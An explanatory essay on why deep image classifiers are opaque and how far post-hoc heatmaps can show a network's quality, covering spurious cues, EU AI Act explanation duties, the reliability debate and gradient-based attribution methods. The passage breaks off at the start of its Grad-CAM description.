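# Judging the Quality of Deep Neural Networks: The Black-Box Problem and the Limits of Post-Hoc Visual Explanation

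## Why opaque networks are hard to trust and deploy

A deep neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Hospitals use these networks to read scans, carmakers to detect pedestrians and phone makers to sort photographs. People can inspect a network's inputs, outputs and internal numbers, yet cannot tell why it gives the outputs it does. This is called the black-box problem, or opacity. One common response is to draw a heatmap after training. The heatmap marks how much each region of a picture mattered for one prediction, according to the method used to draw it. An assessor, who judges whether a network is good enough for a given use, may receive heatmaps as evidence alongside the usual test scores.

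### What a deep network computes

The clearest example is an image classifier, a network that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of categories. A typical one is ResNet-50, which Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2015. Its input is a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers. Its output is 1,000 scores, one for each category in the standard version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs of things such as dog breeds, vehicles and kitchen tools. The network computes these scores through about fifty layers of arithmetic, using about 25 million weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the arithmetic does.

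Each layer consists of units, and each unit performs a small calculation. In simplified form, it multiplies its inputs x₁, …, xₙ by its weights w₁, …, wₙ, adds up the products and a constant b, and replaces a negative result with zero:

h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The results of one layer serve as the inputs of the next. The last layer yields a score s for each category, and a final formula turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as the network's confidence in each category k:

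p(k) = exp(s_k) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_1000))

Training sets the network's weights, which start as random numbers. A training program runs a labelled photograph through the network and computes a loss, −log p(y), where p(y) is the network's confidence in the correct category, y. The loss is small when that confidence is high. The program then calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The standard ImageNet training set holds about 1.28 million photographs, and training usually passes through it dozens of times. No person chooses the weights, and the procedure does not specify which features of a photograph the network should use, so the network can use any features that lower the loss.

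Developers judge a trained network with a held-out test, in which they run it on labelled photographs kept out of training and count the correct answers. They keep these photographs separate because a large network can memorise its training data. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which a standard image classifier easily fitted training photographs with randomly assigned labels, even when random noise replaced the photographs. A network can therefore score perfectly on its training data without having learned anything useful.

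### Why the weights do not give reasons

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in machine learning: secrecy, as when a company withholds its model; lack of expertise, since most people cannot read code; and the scale and form of the computation itself. A court order can end secrecy, and a hired specialist can make up for missing expertise, but even a specialist with every file cannot follow a computation of this scale and form. Researchers usually mean this last source when they call a network a black box, and it is the only one that heatmaps address.

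A specialist with the ResNet-50 file can reproduce any of its predictions step by step. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that mathematics and code fully specify a neural network, whereas a physicist's model of a material object may not match the object. He argues that prediction is limited by whether people can make sense of the system. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, similarly point out that a list of every weight and intermediate result would accurately describe how the network reached its output, but nobody could understand or use it for any but trivial problems. Reading ResNet-50's weights at one per second without a break would take almost ten months, and processing a single photograph involves roughly four billion multiplications.

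*How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) names a second source of difficulty besides size, which Boge had described in earlier work. The individual weights have no content of their own. In a weather model, a given number stands for air pressure at a given place because somebody built the model that way, but nobody assigned a meaning to a weight of 0.03 in the thirtieth layer of a classifier. In a plain network of the units described above, doubling a unit's constant and all its incoming weights, while halving its outgoing weights, leaves the network's outputs unchanged for every possible image. Only the joint effect of the weights matters, and that is too large for a person to follow. Boge adds that knowing how a network calculates would still not settle what it has learned about the world, which he treats as a separate problem.

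A small enough decision tree is an inherently interpretable model, which means that people can read its computation without a separate explanation. The tree applies a series of tests to named features, and each path through the tests is a rule, such as "if the applicant has missed more than two payments and has no guarantor, refuse the loan."

Deep networks are hard to read, and theory mostly has not made up for this as it does for gases, whose pressure a physicist can predict without following individual molecules. Nguyen lists some regularities that do hold. For instance, more computation in training tends to improve performance, and a network retrained on new data tends to lose what it learned from the old. These regularities apply within closely related settings, and an assessor cannot use them to predict which X-ray a given classifier will misread. Researchers disputed in 2026 whether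 networks are as unreadable as people had supposed, but somebody who opens the file of an ordinary classifier still finds only numbers, which do not explain its decisions.

### What can go wrong

The most familiar reason to worry about opacity is that a network may rely on the wrong cue without anybody noticing. Training rewards any feature that lowers the loss, so a network may come to depend on a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection with the task. Guidotti and colleagues retell two well-known stories of this kind. In the first, which is probably a legend since nobody has traced it to a documented project, a military classifier separated enemy tanks from friendly ones with high accuracy in testing but did badly in the field, because the photographs of enemy tanks were all taken on overcast days and those of friendly tanks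 on sunny ones. In the second, a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. This classifier did exist, but Marco Ribeiro and colleagues trained it badly on purpose, to see whether people would spot the fault. Other classifiers have learned spurious signals by accident, including one that recognised horses by a photographer's tag.

Opacity also makes failures hard to foresee. Guidotti and colleagues describe experiments in which changing an image too slightly for a person to notice caused a network to label it as something else. In related experiments, networks assigned 99.99% confidence to images in which people could recognise nothing. Nobody would have predicted either result from the networks' good test scores. An engineer can read a conventional program's code to see how it will handle an unusual input, but developers of a network have to search for bad inputs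 by trial or wait for users to encounter them.

BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European Consumer Organisation, argues that people who do not know how a decision about them was made cannot detect an error or challenge it. It cites a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) at the EU's Court of Justice. A customer wanted a phone contract, but an automated score marked her as financially unreliable, and the company refused to explain, citing trade secrets among other grounds. The Court ruled that she had a right to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles behind the result. BEUC does not describe the scoring system as a neural network, and the obstacle in court was partly secrecy. Had the system been a network with 25 million weights, disclosing them all would have ended the secrecy, but the customer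 would still not have known whether an old debt or a wrong address had counted against her.

Programs that are not opaque can also make unfair decisions. Guidotti and colleagues describe a computer program that St George's Hospital Medical School in London used to screen applicants in the 1970s and 1980s, which lowered the chances of women and ethnic minorities. It had no field for ethnicity and used surnames and places of birth instead. The program was simple enough for people to identify the inputs responsible.

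Opaque networks are also hard to repair. Sheh and Monteath imagine an autonomous military machine whose image recognition mistakes a turtle for a weapon. Anish Athalye and colleagues had shown by 2018 that such an error can happen, using a 3D-printed turtle that a standard classifier labelled as a rifle from most angles. The people in charge of the military machine would want to know which parts of the image led to the error and how training produced it. Only the training explanation would suggest where else the machine would make the same mistake and how to correct it. A network has no faulty line of code to rewrite. Developers can add photographs of turtles and train it again, but it may then recognise the turtle and still mistake tortoises or crabs for weapons.

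All four worries concern a network's trustworthiness, meaning whether it deserves reliance in a particular use. This is separate from trust, which is an attitude people hold towards it. Hospital staff may trust a classifier that fails on their patients, or ignore one that would have helped. Sheh and Monteath hold that a system has to demonstrate competence, honesty and the absence of an ulterior motive before people will trust it, and they regard explanations as a vital part of that demonstration. Yet a well-made explanation could increase trust without changing the network. The assessor has to establish trustworthiness, and can't treat other people's increased confidence as evidence of it.

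### What European law requires

The EU has written some of these concerns into the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, which places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Annex I covers products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it.

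According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* page, the article mainly requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret their output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested level of accuracy and robustness, and any foreseeable circumstances that could lower that level. The instructions must cover performance for specific groups of people only "when appropriate" and the system's technical capabilities for explaining its output only "where applicable". The article therefore does not require anyone to make a network's inner workings readable, and it names no particular technique such as heatmaps. A provider could meet a good part of the requirements by carefully reporting test results.

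Article 86 gives a right to the person whom a decision affects. According to the consolidated text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, which the European Commission runs, that person can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the system played in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right has several limits:

- The decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system from Annex III, and the systems under point 2 of that annex, which concerns critical infrastructure, are exempt.
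- The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

BEUC reads the last limit to mean that Article 86 does not apply where the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already grants an explanation, as it did in the Austrian case. According to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, this overlap will probably limit Article 86's practical effect. The right does not cover a classifier that is high-risk only because it forms part of a medical device.

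The duties on high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. The amending regulation postpones them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were not ready (Council of the EU, 2026). The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, dates the amendment's entry into force to 27 July 2026. As of October 2026, Article 13 therefore does not yet bind any provider. Once it applies, it will generally cover systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

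The amendment does not include Article 86, which sets out the right to an explanation, in its list of postponed provisions, and FPF notes that the general starting date of August 2026 stands. Formally, the right already applies. But it refers to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so how much effect the right has before then is open to argument.

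### The argument that reliability is enough

Some philosophers think the demand for explanation is misplaced. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London argues from medical practice. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew its mechanism, and they were right to, because experience had shown that it relieved pain. Medicine has also had many satisfying explanations that turned out to be wrong, and treatments based on them did harm. London argues that where causal knowledge is weak, careful empirical proof that a system is accurate matters more than an explanation of how it gets its results, and that insisting on an explanation may deprive patients of a more accurate tool.

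Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma, in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), offer a more general theory, which they call computational reliabilism. A doctor may justifiably believe the output of an opaque system if the system is reliable, meaning that it gives correct results most of the time. Evidence of reliability comes from formal verification and validation, tests of whether results hold up when conditions vary, the record of similar past systems, and expert judgement, none of which requires seeing inside the system. They also doubt that explanation removes the problem, since an explanatory model placed on top of an opaque one needs its own justification. They acknowledge that a doctor needs justified belief in an output before acting on it, but that ethical questions about responsibility and the patient's own choice remain.

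Even Guidotti and colleagues, who favour explanation, accept that any black box is acceptable when nothing important depends on its output, as when a program only reports whether a photograph contains a cat. The disagreement is about uses where errors can hurt someone.

Schuster and Boge reply that nobody knows how to judge when a given network has had enough tests, or diverse enough ones. Suppose a classifier labels 95% of 10,000 held-out images correctly. If those images are a random sample from one hospital, the classifier's true accuracy at that hospital is statistically likely to be within about half a percentage point of 95%. The same calculation gives no margin for a hospital with different scanners, because it assumes that new images come from the same source as the tested ones. A spurious signal present in both the training and held-out images would raise the test score but disappear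 in the new setting. The test therefore shows that the classifier is reliable only under the conditions tested. The imperceptibly altered images are a further reason for caution, because the network misclassifies them even though they are very close to images it handles correctly.

The aspirin comparison is also weaker here. A drug trial supports conclusions about later patients because people share much of their physiology, though doctors still watch for groups who respond differently to the drug. If a classifier depends on a mark left by one scanner, there is no comparable reason to expect it to work on images from another.

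A reliabilist can answer that narrow testing calls for wider testing, such as external validation on data from other institutions, and Durán and Jongsma do count tests under varied conditions among their evidence. The dispute then depends on whether anyone can list in advance the conditions that will matter. An engineer can list nearly all of them for a camera above one conveyor belt, with fixed lighting and a single product. This is much less likely for a diagnostic network that will move between hospitals and stay in use for years, so the objection to relying on testing is strong there. Testing leaves a gap in such cases, but whether explanations fill it depends on how well they match what the network does.

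### Post-hoc explanation and its two standards

Most explanations of deep networks' behaviour are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after training, without changing the network. For image classifiers, the explanation is usually a heatmap, also called a saliency map or attribution map. An attribution method produces the heatmap by scoring how much each input feature, such as a pixel, contributed to one output. Guidotti and colleagues would call this local interpretability, because it concerns the reasons for a single decision. Global interpretability would mean understanding the model's whole logic, for every outcome it can produce.

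Sheh and Monteath also note that a heatmap shows which attributes of the image played a part, but not how the network used them. If the heatmap highlights the snow in a picture of a wolf, the viewer learns that the snow mattered, but cannot tell whether its brightness, its texture or the absence of grass made the difference.

An explanation of a network's decision can be judged by its faithfulness, which is how closely it matches what the network relies on, or by its plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a person. The two can differ because, as Sheh and Monteath put it, infinitely many explanations fit any one decision, much as infinitely many curves pass through a single point, and only one of them matches the process that produced the decision. Plausibility is enough for some purposes, and they give the example of a service robot whose user only wants to feel at ease with its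 behaviour. For finding faults or predicting failures, they consider it vital to know whether an explanation reflects the underlying process.

Complete faithfulness is also out of reach for anything a person can take in. Schuster and Boge describe the trade-off, which they take from the philosopher Anders Søgaard, as a minimisation problem. For a network f, the aim is to find an explanation g that makes

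D(f, g) + λ · size(g)

as small as possible, where D measures how far the explanation departs from the network and λ expresses how much brevity is worth. A full copy of ResNet-50 brings D down to zero and has 25 million weights. A heatmap at the resolution of the input has about 50,000 values and concerns one photograph. The right balance depends on the purpose, and Schuster and Boge expect somebody who is hunting for errors in a model to need more faithfulness than somebody who wants to know whether to accept one prediction.

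Explanations with high plausibility but low faithfulness are dangerous for an assessor. Suppose the wolf classifier relies on snow, but an attribution method produces a heatmap that highlights the animal's muzzle and ears. The heatmap matches how a zoologist would identify a wolf, so the assessor approves the network, which then fails on a wolf in a green field. A faithful method would have highlighted the snow, but an assessor might well have mistaken that odd result for a defect in the method.

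## Stating what must be shown, and why heatmaps alone cannot show it

The claim that a network is good enough includes several claims, and evidence for one may be useless for another. Before a hospital relies on a classifier that flags signs of disease on chest X-rays, for example, an assessor would want to establish five claims.

| Claim | What it means for the X-ray classifier | What a heatmap could contribute |
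|---|---|---|
| Population accuracy | It is right for a stated share of the patients the hospital will scan | A clue to why a known error happened |
| Group performance | That share is about as high for women, older patients or patients scanned in bed | A hint that the network uses different regions for different groups |
| Stability | That share holds up when the scanners, staff or patients change | A warning, if it highlights something that will change, such as a scanner's mark |
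| Calibration | When it reports 90% confidence, it is right about 90% of the time | Almost nothing |
| Valid cues | It relies on signs of disease and not on spurious signals | Direct evidence, as far as the heatmap is faithful |

Only the last claim concerns how the network arrives at its outputs. The other four depend on how often the outputs match the correct answers, which a heatmap does not contain.

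Heatmaps might still help indirectly, if predictions based on the right part of an image are more often correct. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this idea. They trained two classifiers, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. They then ran both on new X-rays from the same hospital, from Stanford Hospital and from two hospitals in Hanoi, which gave 303,768 decisions per classifier. For each heatmap they examined, they calculated its concentration on the chest:

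C = (share of the highlighting inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

C equals 1 when the highlighting spreads evenly over the image and rises as it concentrates on the chest. For the convolutional network, the median C was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and wrong flags. In a random pair of one correct and one wrong flag, the correct one had the higher C 48.4% of the time at the training hospital, 48.7% at Stanford and 61.8% in Hanoi. Guessing would give 50%. Ranking the pairs by the network's confidence instead gave 64.6%, 60.7% and 68.5%. Adding C to an error detector based on confidence never improved the result by more than about one percentage point. In Hanoi it made the convolutional network's detector worse, because higher C was slightly associated with wrong flags at the training hospital but was associated with correct flags in Hanoi.

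The same experiment also provides evidence about stability. With decision thresholds set at the training hospital, the convolutional network caught 42% of oedema (fluid in the lungs) cases there and under 1% at Stanford. Across all findings together, C hardly changed. It fell for several individual findings, but for the vision transformer it rose for some and fell for others, so a change in the heatmaps did not indicate whether performance had worsened. On calibration, Chapagai and colleagues cite Mamun and colleagues, who found that highlighting inside the lungs stayed largely stable at new sites while the networks' confidence became less accurate. Chapagai and colleagues measured only one property of heatmaps and had no human readers, so a radiologist might notice something that C misses.

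### The argument from single heatmaps to the whole network

The case against relying on heatmaps alone has five premises:

1. A heatmap concerns one input, one output and one network.
2. It may be unfaithful to that network.
3. Even a faithful heatmap shows where the network found its evidence, not how it used it.
4. A person has to interpret the heatmap and may get it wrong.
5. Network quality concerns all the inputs in the intended use.

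If these premises hold, even many clean heatmaps do not by themselves show that a network is good enough. But some of the premises are stronger than others.

That a heatmap concerns one input is true by construction, but how much this matters depends on what one input reveals about others. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, turned this into a mathematical question. Suppose the assessor knows only that the network computes some function f from a class F. Seeing its output for one input x₀ leaves these candidates:

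F_predict = {g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀)}

Seeing an explanation as well leaves only the candidates that would also have received the same explanation:

F_explain = {g in F_predict : explanation(g, x₀) = explanation(f, x₀)}

They call an explanation informative if F_explain is less complex than F_predict, and they measure a set's complexity by how well its functions can fit random labels. Many attribution methods start from the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with each input value. If f is linear, the output and gradient at a single point x₀ determine the whole function. If f could be any differentiable function, the gradient is not informative at all, because one can bend a function very close to x₀ to give it any gradient there without changing its values elsewhere.

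The proofs concern tabular data, and Günther and colleagues leave images to later work. Training also does not produce just any differentiable function, so the result describes what an assessor can conclude from an explanation when they know almost nothing else about the network. Gradients become informative if the developer can guarantee that the function is smooth enough, or that the explanation holds throughout a region around the input. However, image classifiers can change their answer after an imperceptible change to the image, which suggests that developers of ordinary networks would struggle to give such a guarantee.

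A general argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) supports the second premise, that a heatmap may be unfaithful. Rudin argues that no post-hoc explanation can match a black-box model perfectly, because one that did would equal the model and make the original unnecessary. Any explanation may therefore misrepresent the model for some inputs. If a simplified model agrees with the original 90% of the time, 10% of the explanations are wrong, and the user does not know which.

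Even if a simpler model matched the original on every output, that would not show that both use the same information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simpler model to COMPAS's scores and, because that model used race, accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate a program that does not.

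Rudin's argument fits explanations that are models with outputs of their own. A heatmap makes no predictions, and it can be incomplete without being false. For example, snow may have mattered to the wolf classifier, although saying so leaves out nearly everything the classifier computes. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls arguments like Rudin's the rationalization objection and replies that scientists also learn from idealised models that misdescribe their subject in some respects. Rudin's argument does establish that a heatmap must leave something out. Researchers have to investigate empirically whether a given heatmap is also false about the network, for example by randomising the network's weights.

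Rudin also illustrates that a heatmap can show where the evidence is in an image without showing how the network uses it. She prints two heatmaps for one photograph of a Siberian husky, one marking the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". They look almost the same. Developers usually show only the map for the correct label, which can make both the explanation method and the network look better than they are. She adds that the maps could be identical even if the network were always wrong.

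For one common kind of heatmap, the class activation map, Chapagai and colleagues give a mathematical reason why it cannot act as an independent check. In networks that average a grid of features before a final linear layer, the values M(u, v) of the map for a category satisfy

Σ M(u, v) = N · (s − b)

where N is the number of positions in the grid, s is the category's score and b is a constant. The map spreads over the image the same evidence that the score adds up. A confident false alarm comes from strong evidence for the disease, and on a chest X-ray that evidence usually lies in the chest, as it does for a correct alarm.

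Location is sometimes enough, though. If a heatmap highlights a photographer's tag in the corner of a picture, it hardly matters how the network used the tag, because a tag is not a valid way to recognise a horse. The premise matters most where valid and invalid cues share a region. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung with a tube that lies across the lung, so a coarse heatmap would highlight the same place whether the network relied on the tube or on the disease.

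Human interpretation is also hard to avoid. Software can group similar heatmaps, but a person still has to decide whether a group reflects a sensible strategy. Measuring how often people get this wrong requires experiments with viewers.

The last premise, that quality concerns all intended inputs, applies to accuracy tests as much as to heatmaps, since both rely on samples. But a computer can compare 10,000 outputs with their labels in moments, while a person has to look at each heatmap and has no list of correct answers to compare it with. In practice, people therefore examine far fewer heatmaps than there are images in a test set.

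### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose an assessor draws n images at random from the intended population, examines a heatmap for each and finds no fault. Let π be the true share of images on which the network relies on an invalid cue. If every such case is visible in its heatmap, the chance of finding none is (1 − π)^n. The 95% upper bound on π is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

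(1 − π)^n = 0.05, so π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the same formula for small clinical trials in which no patient suffers the harm being studied. For more than about 30 cases, 3/n approximates it well. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a trial with no recorded harm does not show that a drug is harmless, and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm.

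That question applies to heatmaps too. If a viewer recognises only a share r of the faults, the sample bounds rπ, and the assessor must divide that bound by r to bound π. The table gives the results for a perfect viewer and for one who recognises half the faults.

| Clean heatmaps examined | Upper bound if the viewer recognises every fault | Upper bound if the viewer recognises half |
|---|---|---|
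| 10 | 25.9% | 51.8% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 11.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

At a hospital that takes 100,000 X-rays a year, 50 clean heatmaps are compatible with a fault affecting 5,800 of them, or 11,600 if the viewer misses half the faults. Measuring how many faults viewers miss requires testing them on faults known to be present, as in experiments with planted faults. If viewers cannot recognise a certain kind of fault, no number of clean heatmaps can put an upper limit on how often it occurs.

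The bound is also weaker for groups within the sample. If 12 of 300 randomly chosen X-rays come from children, the overall bound is 1% but the bound for children is 22%. Like the margin of error for test accuracy, the calculation requires a random sample from the intended population, so it does not apply to heatmaps a vendor picked for a brochure.

A small sample of images can easily miss a fault. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, report that coloured patches appear in 1.5% of the training photographs of ordinary moles in a standard skin-lesion dataset. In their experiments, a network trained on this dataset came to depend on the patches. Someone who examined 50 random mole photographs from the dataset would have a 47% chance of seeing no patch.

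### Exposing a fault and excluding one

Finding a fault in a network is much easier than showing that it has none. The claim that a network never relies on a particular invalid cue applies to every image. A single faithful heatmap that shows the network relying on the cue can disprove the claim, but no number of heatmaps that show no such reliance can prove it, because other images remain unexamined.

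The photographer's tag is a case in which a heatmap exposed a classifier's fault. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep network with an older kind of classifier based on Fisher vectors, which summarise small patches of an image. Both scored well on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 labelled photographs. For certain horse pictures, the deep network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's highlighted a source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag, and the people who used the dataset had not noticed. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019) cites this case as one in which a single test image can be enough to detect the misbehaviour.

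Lapuschkin and colleagues checked the heatmap by editing images. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures weakened the older classifier's decision considerably but left the deep network's almost unchanged. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". These tests guard against an unfaithful heatmap, which could suggest a fault that does not exist. They do not show how common the fault is, which determines whether the classifier is still usable.

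Linhardt and colleagues considered a user who receives a network from a third party and has only clean images with which to check it. The user approves the network because its predictions are right and the heatmaps highlight sensible regions. In one experiment, 70% of the training images of the digit 8 contained a small mark. The network lost about 30% of its accuracy when the mark appeared on every digit. Heatmaps of clean digits could not have revealed this problem because those images did not contain the mark. The researchers' remedy weakens the network's response to features that are inactive in the approved images, so the user does not have to find the fault first. This helped with most of the faults they tried but sometimes reduced accuracy on clean images.

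### What accuracy tests miss

Heatmaps are still useful because accuracy tests also miss some flaws. The source tags also appeared in the test photographs, so they raised the older classifier's score.

The deep network had a fault too. Lapuschkin and colleagues had padded the photographs to make them square, and in pictures of aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue sky. The network had learned to use the padding as a sign of an aeroplane, and changing the padding method strongly affected its output. Neither its test score nor their own inspection of heatmaps for all 20 categories revealed this. They found it only with SpRAy, a program that sorts large numbers of heatmaps into groups by similarity. The case therefore supports using heatmaps as evidence, but it also shows that experts can inspect heatmaps and still miss a fault.

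They found a similar problem in a network that played a pinball video game better than people do. Its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers. The network had learned to nudge the table so that the ball passed over a scoring switch again and again. On many real machines, such nudging would end the game. The score was genuine, and whether the strategy was a fault depended on the network's intended use.

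*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) found that such faults are widespread in networks that learn without labels, and that they typically pass ordinary validation and cause errors only after deployment. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) presents a theorem that, for any accuracy loss below 50 percentage points, two models exist that give identical results on every prediction-based check before deployment, but one of them loses at least that much accuracy afterwards. The two models differ in their sensitivity maps, which record how the output responds to small changes in the input.

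Accuracy tests would also have caught the bad model if someone could have obtained the deployment data beforehand. The theorem proves only that such pairs exist, not that a person looking at heatmaps would spot the bad model. It is compatible with the poor results of Chapagai and colleagues, who asked whether heatmaps identify individual wrong predictions. The evidence for heatmaps is better when the task is to find a recurring flaw in how a network makes predictions.

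### Whether a cue is valid

Suppose now that the heatmaps are perfectly faithful and the network is highly accurate. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, ask what these two facts establish together. They describe a chain:

f ← h ← g

Here f is the real phenomenon, h is the model that approximates it, and g is the explanation that approximates the model. Reliability is how well the predictions of h match real outcomes, and faithfulness is how well g matches h. Neither measures whether the model's inner workings resemble those of the phenomenon. Oh and Jin conclude that a reliable model with a faithful explanation can, with support from elsewhere, suggest hypotheses about how the world works, but cannot establish them.

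Their target is scientific claims, such as the claim that a feature highlighted in brain scans helps cause a disease. They accept that reliability justifies belief in a model's predictions. Their most extreme example is a model that agrees with the phenomenon on every possible input but works differently inside. Such a model is therefore no problem for an assessor, because a classifier that was right about every patient would be excellent whatever its mechanism.

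Two of their other examples do carry over to network quality, and both come from a study by DeGrave and colleagues of classifiers that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Faithful heatmaps highlighted, among other things, the letters that mark the left or right side of an X-ray. These markers predicted the diagnosis only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and the classifiers lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The heatmaps displayed reliance on a marker just as they displayed reliance on cloudy lung tissue, so a viewer could tell that the marker was spurious only by knowing what radiologists look for and where the images came from. A heatmap can thus help show which cue a network uses, but not whether that cue is medically valid.

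The other example is the way staff position patients for the X-ray, which was related to the diagnosis in both of the study's datasets. If sick patients always lie differently from healthy ones in every available dataset, a classifier that detects the disease and one that detects the positioning will give identical predictions and get identical test results, and more data of the same kind will not separate them. The assessor would need a sick patient in a healthy patient's position. To get the equivalent, Oh and Jin suggest editing the signs of disease into an image while keeping the position fixed, or finding a ward that positions everybody identically. Both require somebody to suspect positioning first. A heatmap might prompt that suspicion, but posture affects the outline of the whole body and would be much harder to recognise than a letter in the corner.

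## Producing a heatmap

Producing a heatmap for a prediction requires choosing an attribution method, and researchers have published dozens. "Importance" refers to different quantities in different methods, so two correctly computed heatmaps of the same prediction can look quite different. In the formulas below, f(x) is the score that a network gives one chosen category for an image x, before the final step turns scores into confidence.

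### Plain gradients

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from the simplest case. If the score were a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel counted. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image x₀ a linear function approximates it:

f(x) ≈ wᵀx + b, where w = ∂f/∂x at x₀

Software obtains w in a single backward pass through the network. Training uses the same calculation, but for the weights instead of the pixels. Each pixel has three colour values and therefore three gradients, and the heatmap M displays the largest of them in absolute size:

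M(i, j) = max over colours c of |w(i, j, c)|

A pixel is bright in the heatmap if a small change to it in the input image would change the score a lot. The absolute value discards the sign, so the viewer cannot tell whether brightening the input pixel would raise or lower the score.

Sensitivity to small changes is not the same as contribution. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has one input:

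f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a gradient heatmap would leave x blank, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. The same can happen when an image gives a classifier so much evidence of a lesion that making the lesion slightly fainter would not change the output.

Gradient heatmaps of deep networks tend to look like scattered noise. A common remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages the resulting gradients. The averaged heatmap is steadier, but it describes how the network responds to the noisy copies instead of the original image.

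### Integrated gradients and the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues' own method, integrated gradients, deals with the flat region by starting somewhere else. The user picks a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of any features, such as a black image. The software then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real image and accumulates the gradients on the way:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

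In the one-input example with x′ = 0 and x = 2, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. Its average is 1/2, so the feature's score is 2 · 1/2 = 1. In practice, the software adds up gradients at 20 to 300 points along the path. Developers can check the result by confirming that the scores of all the features add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

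Integrated gradients therefore divide the difference between the model's output for this image and its output for the baseline, so the scores depend on the choice of baseline. If the baseline in the example were 1 instead of 0, the feature would score 0, because the output at that baseline is already 1.

With a black baseline, the factor (x_i − x′_i) is 0 for every black pixel, so those pixels score exactly 0 however the network uses them. Air looks dark on an X-ray, so if a network correctly recognised a collapsed lung by the dark gap around it, the heatmap would give that gap low scores.

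Sundararajan and colleagues recommended the black image for object recognition because it contains no objects. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, consider an all-zero baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average image. They cite work in which switching from a zero baseline to an average one could reverse the sign of most features' scores. The mathematical case for integrated gradients does not establish which baseline an assessor should use for a chest X-ray. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that their method was the only one of its kind with certain desirable properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers have since found counterexamples, though the method is unique under other sets of properties.

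### Grad-CAM

Many of the heatmaps in medical papers, with a smooth red blob over part of the image, come from Grad-CAM. It works on convolutional networks such as ResNet-50. The layers of these networks produce feature maps, which are grids that record how strongly a learned pattern appears at each position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, usually took the feature maps A¹, A², … of the last convolutional layer and proceeded as follows:

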